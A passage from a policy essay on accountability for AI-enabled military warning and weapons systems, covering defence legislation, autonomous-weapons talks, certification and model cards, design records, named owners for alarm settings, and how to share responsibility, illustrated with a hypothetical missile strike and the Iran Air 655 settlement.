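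The House narrowly passed its version of the bill in July, and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that in mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, with control of both chambers about to change hands.

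International rules are further off. Governments meeting in Geneva in November agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, after some had refused to accept the word "negotiate". This account comes from Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that summarises press reports. Like the directive, an instrument on weapons would be hard to apply to software that only warns.

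### Certification, records and named officials

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to prove that an AI system meets standards for robustness, oversight and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. A standard "model card" would list the tests, representative training data, known failure modes and suitable uses. The group calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems", which fits the Patriot cases well. It also proposes giving operators at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but too little information to use that time.

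Certification before award would have missed the fault in the hypothetical, because the engineer introduced it later. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, raise the same general problem that AI-enabled systems depend on data and models that keep changing. A certificate would have to cover one version of the model and lapse when someone retrained the model. If the model had reached the duty officer with a card that listed "no recordings of cloud in low sun" among its known gaps, he might have hesitated.

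The essay in The Space Review recommended that missile-defence software record its model version and the options it considered. Design records should document people's choices in the same way. An inquiry would learn most from the tester's note about the gap, the cost of filling it and the name of whoever decided not to fill it. At a congressional hearing in September, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa urged policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards, and warned that complex models make this difficult.

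An organisation also has to read the records. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), an account of the hearing, reports the inspector general's findings on the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm. The programme had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. The near-miss repository in the Senate's draft could decline in the same way.

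The most direct remedy is to name an official responsible for each setting. The Pentagon recently did something similar in a September memo on defences against drones, which assigns each approval hurdle a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for appeals, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo shows that naming owners is administratively possible, but its signature requirement makes refusing a request harder. For an alarm threshold, the signature should instead come from whoever makes a false alarm more likely or removes a check.

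Officers usually change posts every two or three years, so a setting that lasted 15 years would have between five and eight owners. Each should have to review the setting and sign for it on taking over. An owner also needs the power to change the setting, delay an upgrade and tell the crews what is wrong. Without that power, the named official would take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent, as operators at the screen can.

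### Can everyone be responsible without nobody being responsible?

The usual worry about spreading responsibility is that each person will rely on the others. If three independent checks each catch 90 per cent of dangerous faults, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. But if each checker relaxes because two others are also looking, and catches only half the faults, one in eight gets through, compared with one in ten for a single careful checker.

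The worry is therefore justified if people divide the blame for an outcome into shares. A tester who expects to bear a sixth of the blame has a sixth of the reason to spend another week on tests. But each of the six people made a different decision and can answer fully for it. Thompson's method works this way, and courts in many countries treat civil wrongs similarly. If several people cause one injury, the victim may recover the whole loss from any of them, and those who caused it must settle the shares among themselves.

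An inquiry into the hypothetical strike could ask the tester whether she reported the gap, the board why it did not ask about one, and the planner why a single type of sensor was enough. It could ask the head of state why he fired missiles that nobody could recall when he had submarines in reserve. On the facts given, the board, the planner and the head of state bear the most responsibility, because they had the authority to prevent the strike and had either time or a safe alternative. The duty officer bears the least, though he could have mentioned the missing radar more forcefully.

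In Thompson's difficult case, everyone behaved reasonably, so it would be unjust to punish someone merely because people had died. Governments can still compensate people for harm and fix its causes without finding anyone guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air 655, without admitting legal liability. The settlement did not require anyone to explain the order that had labelled every flight from Iran an assumed enemy.
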